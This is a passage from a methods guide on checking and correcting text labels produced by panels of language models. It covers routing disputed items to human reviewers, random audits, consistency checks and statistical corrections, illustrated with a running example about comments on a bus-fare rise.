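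The models disagreed slightly more often on factual claims (41%) than on matters of opinion (38%). The gap could be chance, but the result suggests that disagreement here doesn't mainly reflect subjectivity. Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues point out that checking a factual claim can require finding one detail in a long paper, and two models may use different passages.

### How many reviewers, and whether they may decline to decide

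One reviewer is often not enough for disputed items. In the study by Nahum and colleagues, the two experts judged whether a text was factually consistent with its source. They agreed on only 75.7% of the examples at first (kappa 0.49) and on 93.2% after discussion. The initial rate is about what we would expect on a two-label task from two people who are each right 86% of the time and err independently.

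If three reviewers are each right 85% of the time and err independently, their majority is right 94% of the time. The actual gain in accuracy over a single reviewer is likely to be smaller, since people also share misreadings. A researcher can get the same result with about 2.3 human labels per item instead of three by asking two people and calling in a third only when they disagree.

Reviewers also need a way to say that an item has no clear answer. Relins, Birks and Lloyd (2024), in *Using Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability*, let both models and people label police reports "inconclusive", because many reports only hinted at problems such as homelessness. Without this option, reviewers have to guess, and their guesses enter the dataset as facts. It also helps to ask why the item is unclear. An item should stay undecided if its text lacks the needed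 information, but a gap in the codebook calls for a new rule.

Some items shouldn't receive a label. *AudioProcessBench* (2026), a test of whether models can find errors in reasoning about audio, inspected the most disputed items for defects before human annotation and discarded the defective ones. Dropping every undecidable item is riskier. If mixed comments about buses became more common after the fare rise, leaving them out would change the comparison between the two periods.

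### A worked budget

In Kohli's study, nine models labelled 1,000 MNLI sentence pairs. The consensus label was wrong on 29 of the 319 unanimous items and on about 251 of the 681 disputed ones. Sending every disputed item to human reviewers would therefore cover 90% of the errors while requiring review of 68% of the items. A random sample of the same size would cover 68% of the errors.

The gain in accuracy depends on the reviewers. The table shows the accuracy of the whole dataset after review, assuming reviewers are equally accurate on every item.

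| Items reviewed, most disputed first | Errors reached | Perfect reviewers | Reviewers 85% accurate | Reviewers 70% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 72.0% | 72.0% | 72.0% |
| 200 | 38% | 82.6% | 79.6% | 76.6% |
| 503 | 76% | 93.3% | 85.8% | 78.2% |
| 681 (all disputed) | 90% | 97.1% | 86.9% | 76.7% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 85.0% | 70.0% |

Human review improves labels only where a reviewer is more likely to be right than the panel. With reviewers who are 85% accurate, reviewing only the disputed items gives better labels than having them label everything. The panel is right on 91% of the unanimous items, so these reviewers would introduce more errors there than they corrected. Reviewing the last 178 disputed items, on which the panel split 8–1, adds only about one percentage point to overall accuracy. The panel is already right on 79% of those items, so reviewers who are 70%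 accurate would make the labels worse.

A single reviewer's accuracy on this dataset is probably below 85%. Fewer than 80% of the human annotators chose the gold label on 821 of the 1,000 items, so an annotator picked at random would be right less than 84% of the time overall, and probably less often on the disputed items.

*Auditing the Judge* (2026) gives a formula for the error rate among the items that nobody reviews:

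overall error rate × (1 − share of errors reached) / (1 − share of items reviewed)

If reviewers read the 200 most disputed MNLI items, this is 0.28 × 0.62 / 0.80, or about 22%. By the same formula, reaching more errors always leaves a lower error rate behind for a given dataset and budget, so a study that reports both has only one piece of evidence that its ranking works.

Other tasks give very different results. *SynthAVE* classed 11.1% of its labels as disputed, and 66.8% of those were wrong, compared with 2.4% of the rest. Reviewing the disputed labels therefore reached 78% of the errors and reduced the overall error rate from 9.5% to 2.1%. That estimate assumes that the single expert was always right. If the expert was right 85% of the time, the final error rate would be about 3.8%.

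Reviewing disputed items would have worked much less well in *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring* (2026), where three models marked about 1,000 answers. Their combined score put 156 answers on the wrong side of the pass mark, and all three models made the same mistake on 89 of those. Reviewing all 155 answers on which the models disagreed would have found the other 67 errors, or 43%.

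### Tests against random review

The police study by Relins and colleagues was an early proposal to use entropy to choose which items people review. Each model labelled every report ten times for signs of mental ill health, substance misuse, alcohol dependence and homelessness. The researchers compared each model's majority label with human labels on 500 reports. For every combination of model and prompt, the ten answers had higher entropy where the majority label differed from the human one.

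The results also suggest using different cut-offs for different labels, because agreement with the human labels varied even when entropy was zero. When GPT-4o answered "negative" all ten times, it matched the human label in 98.9% to 100% of cases, depending on the problem. When it answered "positive" all ten times, it matched in 91% of cases for homelessness and 90% for substance misuse. Unanimous "inconclusive" labels rarely matched more than 70% to 80% of the time, so the researchers recommend reviewing all of them.

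In *CoAnnotating*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2023) tested on six datasets whether choosing texts for human labeling by entropy works better than choosing them at random. They had GPT-3.5 label each text seven times, using a different version of the prompt each time. They gave the highest-entropy texts to people and kept the model's majority label for the rest, then trained a small classifier on the combined labels and measured its macro-F1 on test data. They tried four divisions of the work between people and the model on each dataset. Choosing by entropy beat choosing at random in 23 of the 24 comparisons, but only ten of the differences were statistically significant at the 10% level.

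The gains varied by task. When the model labelled 60% of the texts, using entropy to choose which texts went to human reviewers raised the score from 79.8 to 87.4 on news topics, but only from 55.0 to 56.8 on attitudes to abortion. Entropy from repeating one prompt worked less well than entropy from rewording it, because repetition gave most texts the same label every time. The scores are for a classifier trained on the labels, so they measure the labels' accuracy only indirectly.

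Oni, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) tested a different signal in *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication*. They had GPT-5-mini decide whether each change in a cancer patient's drugs began a new line of treatment. They already had clinicians' decisions for 136 patients, so they could simulate several methods of choosing which patients to review. The table shows how many patients clinicians had to review under each method to leave uncorrected errors in no more than 5% of the whole group.

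| Order of review | Patients reviewed |
|---|---|
| Patients with errors first (possible only if the errors are known) | 29.8% |
| Least support from clinicians' earlier decisions first | 44.6% |
| Lowest confidence stated by the model first | 62.2% |
| Random | 81.9% |

The second method groups similar drug changes and records how often clinicians overturn the model's decision in each group. It estimates the chance that a new decision is wrong as

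(*e* + 4π) / (*n* + 4)

where *n* is the number of similar decisions that clinicians have checked, *e* is the number they overturned, and π is a starting estimate based on how consistently they treat that kind of drug change. With few checks, the estimate stays near π. As checks accumulate, it approaches the observed error rate. The method worked well because the errors were concentrated. Changes involving stem-cell transplants made up 8.7% of the decisions but 34% of the errors.

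A bus researcher could combine this idea with vote entropy. If reviewers often overturn the label "positive" on disputed comments about fares, the researcher can move every other fare comment labeled "positive" up the list, including those with a unanimous vote. Vote entropy alone would leave the unanimous ones at the bottom, no matter how many similar errors the reviewers found.

In *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026), experts checked the 40 answers in which a model was least confident and upheld 35. They also upheld all 24 answers in a random sample of the rest. Errors may have been more common among the low-confidence answers, but the samples are too small to be sure, and the reviewers spent most of their effort confirming correct answers.

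*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) tested ways of choosing which TikTok comments to label when training a hate speech classifier. Choosing by entropy did slightly better than choosing at random in most comparisons, but no method reliably beat random choice. That result is about which examples most improve a classifier, so it doesn't count against using entropy to find wrong labels.

### Escalation with a measured cut-off

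A researcher can use a sample of human labels to set a cut-off instead of guessing one. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) presents a method for models that judge which of two texts people would prefer. A cheap model judges first. If its confidence is below a cut-off, a stronger model takes over, and if the strongest model's confidence is also too low, the system gives no answer. A researcher could send those cases to human reviewers.

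The user chooses a target, such as agreement with people on at least 90% of the accepted items. The method then uses a random sample of items with human labels. It starts with a very strict cut-off and calculates an upper limit on the error rate among the items that pass. It relaxes the cut-off step by step and stops before the upper limit exceeds the target error rate, which is 10% in this example.

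In a test on summaries of online posts, the researchers used 500 human-labelled items to set the cut-offs and repeated this 1,000 times with different samples. The method accepted 55.7% of the items on average and met the 90% target in 90.8% of the runs. Accepting GPT-4's judgement whenever it assigned a probability of at least 90% covered 89.6% of the items but met the target in only 42% of the runs. The models are now old, but the comparison shows why a model's stated confidence is a poor substitute for measured accuracy.

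The same procedure works with vote entropy. In a random sample of 500 of Kohli's MNLI items, the models would vote unanimously on about 160 and be wrong on about 15 of those. That is an error rate of 9%, but the upper limit at 90% confidence is about 13%, so with a target of 10% the procedure would not accept even the unanimous labels. It can detect errors the models share because the sample includes items on which they agree. Its guarantee applies only to new items that resemble the sample.

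### Checking labels that already exist

When a dataset already has labels, a confident panel of models can help find mistakes in them. Nahum and colleagues ran four models with four prompts each and averaged the models' probabilities for each label. They tested this on 160 examples from each of four public datasets about factual consistency. Whenever the combined answer differed from the existing label, two experts decided which was right.

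The models disagreed with the existing label on about 182 of the 640 examples, and the experts found that about 84 of those labels were wrong. Label error rates ranged from 6% to 21% across the four datasets, but these figures are probably too low because the experts didn't recheck labels that the models agreed with. When the models' combined confidence was above 95%, more than two-thirds of the labels they disagreed with were wrong.

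Comparing the models' labels with existing ones selects almost the opposite items from a ranking by vote entropy. The best candidates for review are those on which the models agree strongly with one another but not with the existing label. The comparison can also expose errors the models share, since the existing label was not an error in nearly a third of the cases where they most confidently disagreed with it. This method requires a second source of labels, which the bus researcher doesn't have.

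### Revising the codebook instead of single labels

Correcting labels one at a time improves only the items that people read. He et al. instead used disputed items to improve the codebook, then had the models apply it to other items. Their project sorts what mathematics tutors say to students into 29 kinds of teaching move, plus "none". Two education experts wrote an early codebook and spent six months labelling, discussing hard cases and revising it.

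For the experiment, six models used the early codebook to label 6,595 utterances that the experts had not seen. The researchers then tested three ways of using the experts' time:

- **Codebook verifying:** GPT-5.6 Sol proposed changes to the codebook after reading disputed cases, and the experts accepted, rejected or edited them.
- **Question answering:** GPT-5.6 Sol turned recurring disputes into questions, such as how to separate two similar labels. The experts answered without seeing the cases.
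- **Rationale labelling:** Each expert labelled 60 disputed utterances and gave a reason for each label, without seeing the models' labels. GPT-5.6 Sol used the labels and reasons to rewrite the codebook.

The six models then used each codebook to label 4,032 other utterances, for which the experts had already agreed on labels. The accuracy figures are averages over eight ways of combining the models' votes.

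| Codebook | Time per expert | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Early codebook | – | 53.4% |
| Revised by GPT-5.6 Sol alone | None | 53.1% |
| Codebook verifying (best version) | 0.9 hours | 53.7% |
| Question answering (best version) | 3.0 hours | 60.5% |
| Rationale labelling | 2.8 hours | 64.9% |
| Experts' codebook after six months | About 300 hours on the whole project | 57.8% |

GPT-5.6 Sol had information on where the models disagreed, but not on which side of a boundary the experts would choose. That probably explains why its own revision didn't help. Having experts edit its proposals barely helped either, but having them decide real cases and explain their decisions provided the missing information. Most of the improvement came on the labels with the most disagreement. Their F1 score, weighted by how common each label was, rose from 0.295 to 0.568.

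For each of 12 labels, the researchers sent the experts ten utterances, chosen to cover as many competing labels as possible. They used entropy only to break ties, because if they had sent the 120 utterances with the highest entropy, the experts might have settled the same dispute repeatedly.

Improving a labeling rule can fix more labels than correcting disputed items one at a time. The 120 utterances are 1.8% of the 6,595, so correcting them individually could have raised accuracy on that set by at most 1.8 percentage points. The new codebook raised accuracy on the test set by 11.5 points. A similar gain on the 6,595 utterances would mean about 760 more correct labels, and the codebook can also improve labels for later transcripts.

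Adding a rule to the codebook can even correct errors that all the models made. Suppose a disputed comment sarcastically praises the new fares, and the reviewer adds a rule that such jokes are negative. When the models label all the comments again, they may also correct "worth every penny", a sarcastic comment that no reviewer saw because every model had labelled it positive. This only works if the models can recognise such jokes once they have the rule. A rule also can't fix scattered errors unrelated to the codebook.

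The result depended on more work than those three hours. The experts had already spent six months on the task, so their reasons drew on what they had learned. They also did rationale labelling last of the three methods, after thinking about the codebook twice more. The study covers one project with two experts, who did not label and explain a random sample of utterances for comparison. It therefore supports asking for reasons more strongly than it supports choosing cases by disagreement.

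A revision can also make a codebook worse. One version that combined the experts' edits with early entries for the other labels scored 52.0%, below the codebook it was meant to improve. A researcher should test new rules on items with human labels before relabelling everything.

### Errors that review doesn't reach

Reviewers who see only disputed items will never catch an error that all the models make. In the earlier example of the fare rise, the panel mistook jokes for praise, which hid the increase in complaints. If all five models made that mistake on every joke, reviewers could read every disputed comment and still miss the increase.

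Researchers can't infer how many errors remain among the unreviewed labels from how many labels reviewers overturn. Perfect reviewers would overturn 37% of the disputed labels in Kohli's MNLI data, and 9.1% of the unanimous labels would still be wrong. In *SynthAVE*, 66.8% of the disputed labels were wrong, but only 2.4% of the others were. A researcher who assumed that a higher overturn rate meant more errors among the unreviewed labels would wrongly expect *SynthAVE* to have the higher error rate there.

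Reviewed items are also a poor basis for comparing models. In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026), a panel of models picked 363 of 4,917 benchmark items for professional lexicographers to check. According to the paper, these items are not a random sample, because strong models had disagreed with their existing labels. A model's score on them could be much higher or lower than its score on the full benchmark. To estimate the accuracy of the unreviewed labels, people have to check a random sample of those labels too.

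## Checking the labels on which the models agree

Most unanimous labels are right, so reviewing a random sample of them finds few errors per hour. A researcher can also test the labels without human labels, by asking the models the same question in two opposite forms and looking for contradictions, or by giving the models evidence against their shared answer and seeing whether they keep it.

### Asking about the opposite claim

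Gorbett and colleagues ask two models about a claim and its opposite in separate questions, such as whether sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two and whether it is larger. Exactly one claim is true, so a model that accepts both has made a mistake, whichever claim is false. If both models accept both claims, they have accepted the same false claim. The share of pairs on which this happens is called the *consistency floor* because the true rate of shared error can't be lower.

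Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. In 6 of those 10, they both also accept the true claim, so the floor is 6%. In the other 4, they both reject the true claim. No calculation on the unlabelled answers can identify those 4, because the answers are consistent and would be the same if the accepted claim were true.

The study covered 15 models with public weights, from five families, and five datasets. It calculated the floor on four of the datasets, because the answers in the fifth, TruthfulQA, are not logical opposites. The floor accounted for 71% to 98% of the errors that pairs of models shared, but partly because the models tended to answer "yes" to everything. With that tendency removed, it accounted for 30% to 78%. On the three harder datasets, 8% to 37% of what two models both accepted was then false, while the floor was only 2% to 11%.

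The bus researcher could ask each model whether a passenger is complaining and, separately, whether the passenger is not complaining. A model that mistakes "worth every penny" for praise will answer "no" and then "yes". Those answers are consistent, so the error won't raise the floor, and a floor of zero doesn't show that the labels are correct. A floor above zero proves that there is a problem, as long as exactly one of the two claims is true. If a mixed comment supports both claims, accepting both isn't necessarily a mistake.

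Pairing models from different families reduced shared error very little. Gorbett and colleagues also read the models' judgements with *probes*, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity. With one type of probe, both models accepted 9.8% of the false claims in same-family pairs and 8.9% in mixed-family pairs. With another type, the figures were 8.4% and 8.9%, so mixing families didn't help. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so family is a poor guide to how often a particular pair will share an error.

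Probes can also help decide which agreed claims to read first. When Gorbett and colleagues ranked the jointly accepted claims by how close the less certain probe was to changing its answer, 23% of the top tenth were false, compared with 10% of all jointly accepted claims. However, training probes requires some labelled claims and access to the models' internals, which developers of commercial models rarely provide.

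### Giving the models evidence against their answer

*Unanimously Wrong* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) tested unanimous answers to multiple-choice medical questions by searching for evidence against them. Its system, which comes from *From Conflict to Consensus* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), gives eight answers to each question. Wang, Wang and Yang liken the eight answers to a panel of physicians, but all eight come from one model, sampled at a temperature of 0.7. The study tested three models, each with about 8 billion parameters, but never mixed them, so a unanimous answer shows only that one model gave the same answer eight times. The method in *From Conflict to Consensus* also draws every candidate answer in a round from a single model.

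The main results are for Qwen3-8B:

| Benchmark | Questions with eight matching answers | Matching answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 59% | 13.4% |
| MMLU-Pro, medicine | 59% | 17.7% |
| MedMCQA | 55% | 22.3% |
| MedXpertQA | 29% | 79.0% |

The system did little better than guessing on the expert-level questions in MedXpertQA, but it still gave the same answer eight times to more than a quarter of them.

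To test a unanimous answer, the model writes two to four search queries for evidence that could contradict it. The system retrieves up to eight documents from a medical collection. The model then answers the question eight more times with those documents in view, with instructions to change its answer only if the evidence warrants it. The consensus counts as overturned if the majority no longer gives the original answer.

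In one case, a patient who had been in hospital for a week after a stroke developed pneumonia. All eight answers named a bacterium that usually causes pneumonia outside hospitals. The search queries were about infections caught in hospital, and when the model was given the documents they retrieved, all eight answers changed to the correct bacterium. The original question had mentioned the hospital stay, but the model's first answers had not accounted for it.

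Across the first three benchmarks, the evidence overturned 14.0% to 26.5% of the wrong answers and 3.3% to 5.5% of the right ones. On MedQA, telling the model to reconsider without giving it any documents overturned no answers, and unrelated documents overturned only 1.0% of the wrong ones, so the changes depended on the content of the evidence. Llama 3.1 8B changed its answers much more readily, including up to 54.2% of its wrong answers and up to 28.3% of its right ones.

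When the test overturns an answer, a person should review the question before the answer is replaced. Qwen3-8B gave 746 unanimous answers on MedQA, of which 100 were wrong. The test overturned about 14 of the wrong answers and about 27 of the 646 right ones, so about two-thirds of the answers it overturned had been right. Among the 705 answers it left unchanged, about 12% were wrong, compared with 13.4% of all 746.

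Instead of searching a medical library, the bus researcher could add context that the models didn't have the first time, such as the date of the fare rise or the post a passenger was replying to. If the models then change their label for "worth every penny", a person should read the comment.

### What a random audit shows

An *audit*, in which people label a random sample, can measure the error rate, whereas the tests above give only indirect evidence of it. If 1% of a large set of unanimous labels were wrong, a random sample of 300 would have a 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, chance of containing no errors. A researcher who finds no errors in 300 labels can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. In general, when an audit finds no errors, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of labels checked.

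The table gives the 95% upper limit on the error rate for audits that find a few errors:

| Labels audited | No errors found | One error found | Three errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% | 7.6% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% | 2.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.8% |

The required sample size hardly depends on the size of the dataset, so checking 300 labels is about as informative for a million comments as for 10,000. For a small dataset, the upper limit on the error rate is slightly lower. If the bus researcher checks 300 of the 900 unanimous comments and finds no errors, the other 600 probably contain no more than 7.

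These limits assume that the auditor is always right, which matters a great deal when errors are rare. Suppose a task has two labels, 3% of the unanimous labels are wrong, and the auditor has a 95% chance of labeling each comment correctly. The auditor will disagree with the models on about 7.7% of the comments, and more than 60% of those disagreements will be the auditor's mistakes. A second person should therefore check every disagreement, preferably without knowing which label came from the models. The audit will still miss errors that the auditor and the models both make.

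Even when the average error rate is low, one group of items can have many errors. In the medical study, 26% of the unanimous MedQA answers on emergency medicine were wrong, about twice the overall rate, although this was only 11 of 42 questions. A researcher who plans to compare two groups should audit each one separately. For the bus comments, the researcher would audit one sample from before the fare rise and another from after it.

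### Disputed labels, unanimous labels or both

Where the audit should look depends on whether its purpose is to find errors or to estimate how many there are. In the earlier example, 27 of the 900 unanimous bus comments and 33 of the 100 disputed ones have wrong labels. The researcher could spend 100 human labels in three ways:

| Comments audited | Errors found, on average | Error rates the audit can estimate |
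|---|---|---|
| All 100 disputed | 33 | Disputed only |
| 100 of the 900 unanimous | 3 | Unanimous only |
| 50 disputed and 50 unanimous | 18 | Disputed, unanimous and overall |

The mixed audit in the last row can estimate the overall error rate if the researcher picks comments at random within each group and records each comment's chance of selection. A disputed comment has a 1 in 2 chance of selection, so it counts as 2 comments in the estimate, and a unanimous comment has a 1 in 18 chance, so it counts as 18.

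Suppose the mixed audit finds 17 errors among the disputed comments and 2 among the unanimous ones. The estimated total is 17 × 2 + 2 × 18, or 70 errors, which is 7% of the dataset. Without the weights, the estimate would be 19 errors in 100 comments, or 19%, which is too high because the audit deliberately oversampled disputed comments.

This estimate depends heavily on the 2 errors among the unanimous comments. One more would raise it by 1.8 percentage points. The estimate of the overall error rate is most precise when about 77 of the 100 labels go to unanimous comments, because there are nine times as many of them, even though they contain fewer errors. If people have already read every disputed comment, the researcher can use the whole audit on unanimous ones.

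### Correcting an overall estimate

The bus researcher mainly wants to know how many complaints there were, and an audit can correct that count without finding every wrong label. Code a complaint as 1 and any other comment as 0. The corrected share is

(1 / *N*) × [Σ model label + Σ (human label − model label) / π]

where *N* is the number of comments and π is a comment's chance of being in the audit. The first sum runs over all the comments and the second over the audited ones. Wang and Li (2026), in *Beyond Hard Labels*, use a regression version of this formula, which belongs to a family of methods called *prediction-powered inference*.

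In the fare-rise example, the panel finds 145 complaints among the 500 comments from each period, but the true numbers are 150 before the rise and 190 after it. Suppose the researcher audits 100 random comments from each period, so π is 0.2 and each difference counts five times. A typical audit would find 1 missed complaint from before the rise and 9 from after it. The corrected counts are 145 + 5 = 150 and 145 + 45 = 190, or 30% and 38% of the comments.

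A real audit would rarely match the true values exactly. The 95% margin of error on the increase of 8 percentage points is about 5 points. If the researcher ignored the models and used only the 200 human labels, the margin would be about 12 points, too wide to show that complaints had increased.

The correction is still needed when model labels closely match human labels. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that if the two match on a share *r* of the items, an estimate based on the model labels can be off by as much as 1 − *r* in either direction. The bus labels from after the fare rise reach that limit. They are right on 91% of the comments but understate the share of complaints by nine percentage points, because every error is a missed complaint.

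Errors in both directions don't usually cancel either. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows that a model's raw count tends to be too high for rare labels and too low for common ones. Suppose a model finds 80% of complaints and wrongly flags 5% of other comments. If 5% of the comments are complaints, it will label about 9% of them as complaints. If 38% are complaints, it will label about 34% that way. The two kinds of error cancel only when the true share is 20%.

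*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that when people use a model to compare two AI systems, a correction that works for one system may not work for the other. The same applies to the two periods. If the researcher pooled the audits and corrected both periods by the average of five percentage points, both would come out at 34%, and the increase would disappear again.

### How many human labels the models save

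With unlimited model labels, the best correction of this kind makes each human label worth

1 / (1 − ρ²)

human labels, where ρ is the correlation between the model labels and the human ones. A correlation of 0.5 makes each label worth 1.3, and a correlation of 0.9 makes it worth 5.3. For the bus comments from after the fare rise, ρ is about 0.82, so each human label is worth up to 3.

Dorner and colleagues prove a much lower limit on how many human labels can be saved in the common practice of having a judge model grade another model's answers as right or wrong. If the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, no unbiased method can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half. The limit applies to any source of yes-or-no grades, including a panel's majority vote.

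A task with two possible answers shows why a weak judge helps so little. The judge marks an answer wrong whenever it would have given the other one, so it does this when either it or the model it is grading is wrong, but not both. If the judge makes at least as many errors as that model, at least half of the answers it marks wrong are right. A judge can even reverse a ranking. If several models are right on every question the judge gets right, the most accurate one disagrees with the judge most often and gets the lowest score.

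In practice, the savings were usually smaller than the limit. In tests on MMLU and on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot conversations, Dorner and colleagues found savings of more than half only when the leading models of the time graded much weaker ones. The theorem doesn't limit the bus researcher in the same way, because the panel labels passengers' comments rather than grading a model that may be better than the panel.

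Using a model's probability for each category, instead of only its most likely label, can reduce the number of human labels needed. Wang and Li asked three models, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3-32B, for these probabilities on sentences from news articles, online comments that might be hateful, and reports of protests. For each dataset, they estimated differences between groups, such as how much more often left-leaning or right-leaning outlets print opinion than centrist ones. They compared the full probabilities with the most likely label alone, drawing 2,000 different samples of human labels for each comparison.

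The probabilities gave better estimates than the single labels in all nine combinations of model and dataset with human correction, but in only five without it. With correction, they reduced the average error by 3.4% to 20.8% when the formula used the model's output directly, and by 0.6% to 4.1% when a small statistical model first learned from the audited texts how to predict the human label.

Using probabilities saved a modest amount of human work. With the second method, the gain was equivalent to saving 6% to 12% of the human labels on news sentences and 7% to 11% on protests, at the smaller budgets that Wang and Li highlight. On hateful comments, it ranged from nothing to about 6%. But the probabilities require no extra human work, so there's little reason to discard them. The formula accepts any number between 0 and 1 in place of the model label, so the bus researcher could use the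 share of the five models that voted "complaint". The study tested one model at a time, so we don't know how much vote shares would help.

Correction can also make estimates slightly worse. On the protest reports, the estimates were off by 3.4 to 4.1 percentage points on average without any correction and by 4.1 to 4.4 points with the learned correction. Correction removes bias but adds random error from the small audit, and here the bias was too small for correction to help. Correction clearly helped on the news sentences, where direct correction reduced the error with Qwen3-32B's probabilities from 16.8 points to 9.8. Without human labels, a researcher can't tell whether the bias is large enough for correction to help.

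A corrected estimate can be worse than one from human labels alone when the correlation between model and human labels is weak. On the hateful comments, direct correction with GPT-5.6 Luna's probabilities gave an average error of 5.8 points, compared with 5.2 for the human labels alone. As a remedy, Dorner and colleagues describe a weighted average of the two estimates, which gives the corrected one less weight when the correlation is weaker. With the best weight, the result is never less precise than the human-only estimate.

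### When a text has no single right label

All of these corrections treat the human label as the truth, which makes little sense for a comment with two defensible labels. Nakamura and colleagues, whose experiments linked disagreement between models to ambiguous texts, propose reporting the range of results that those texts allow. They call the ends of this range *ambiguity-aware bounds*. For the share of negative comments, they are

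lower bound = clear negative comments / all comments

upper bound = (clear negative comments + ambiguous comments) / all comments

The lower bound counts every ambiguous comment as not negative, and the upper bound counts every one as negative. Suppose each period has 500 bus comments, of which 50 are ambiguous. If 140 of the clear comments are negative before the fare rise and 175 are negative after it, the bounds are 28% and 38% before, and 35% and 45% after. The change is between a fall of 3 percentage points and a rise of 17, so we can't tell from these data whether negative comments became more common.

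That range may be wider than necessary. Its endpoints come from counting every ambiguous comment as negative in one period and none in the other, and no sensible codebook would include such a rule. If all the ambiguous comments mix praise with complaint, a single rule would cover them all, and negative comments would rise by 7 points whether or not that rule counted mixed comments as negative. The full range is more appropriate when the comments are ambiguous for different reasons.

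To estimate the bounds, people judge whether each comment in a random sample is ambiguous, and the models' disagreement serves as a rough guide for the rest. Suppose the panel splits on 100 of 1,000 comments, and people review a random 200. Among those 200, they find 9 split comments that are clear and 6 unanimous ones that are ambiguous. Each reviewed comment represents 5, so the estimated number of ambiguous comments is 100 − 45 + 30, or 85. About 30 of those had a unanimous vote, so the researcher would have missed them without the random sample.

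The bounds also assume that the labels of clear texts are right. The researcher can relax this assumption by having the reviewers correct the wrong labels they find in the sample, as in the formula for the overall estimate. When in doubt, reviewers should call a text ambiguous. Nakamura and colleagues point out that calling a clear text ambiguous only widens the range, while missing an ambiguous text can make the range too narrow.

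They applied the method to a study of which countries treat climate change as a security issue at the United Nations. The study compared the permanent members of the Security Council and small island states with other countries. Seven models labelled 4,525 passages from speeches, and the three researchers reviewed a random 200 and judged 24 of them ambiguous. Using the models' labels directly, or correcting them with human labels, gave fairly precise estimates. But an estimated difference could change direction depending on how the ambiguous passages were classified. More human labels of the same kind would make the corrected estimate look even more precise without settling how to classify those passages.

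If several people label the same sample, the researcher can also test whether models could replace one of them. Calderon, Reichart and Dror proposed the *alternative annotator test* for this purpose in 2025. It needs at least three people. The test leaves out each person in turn and compares how well the model and that person match the others. The model passes if it does as well as or better than at least half of the people, after an allowance for being cheaper. The researcher can test a panel's consensus label in the same way.

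Passing the test justifies replacing people better than high agreement between models does, because the test compares the models' labels with human judgements and allows for people disagreeing with one another. But the result is an average over the sample, so a panel could pass while mislabelling every sarcastic comment if the sample contains only a few.
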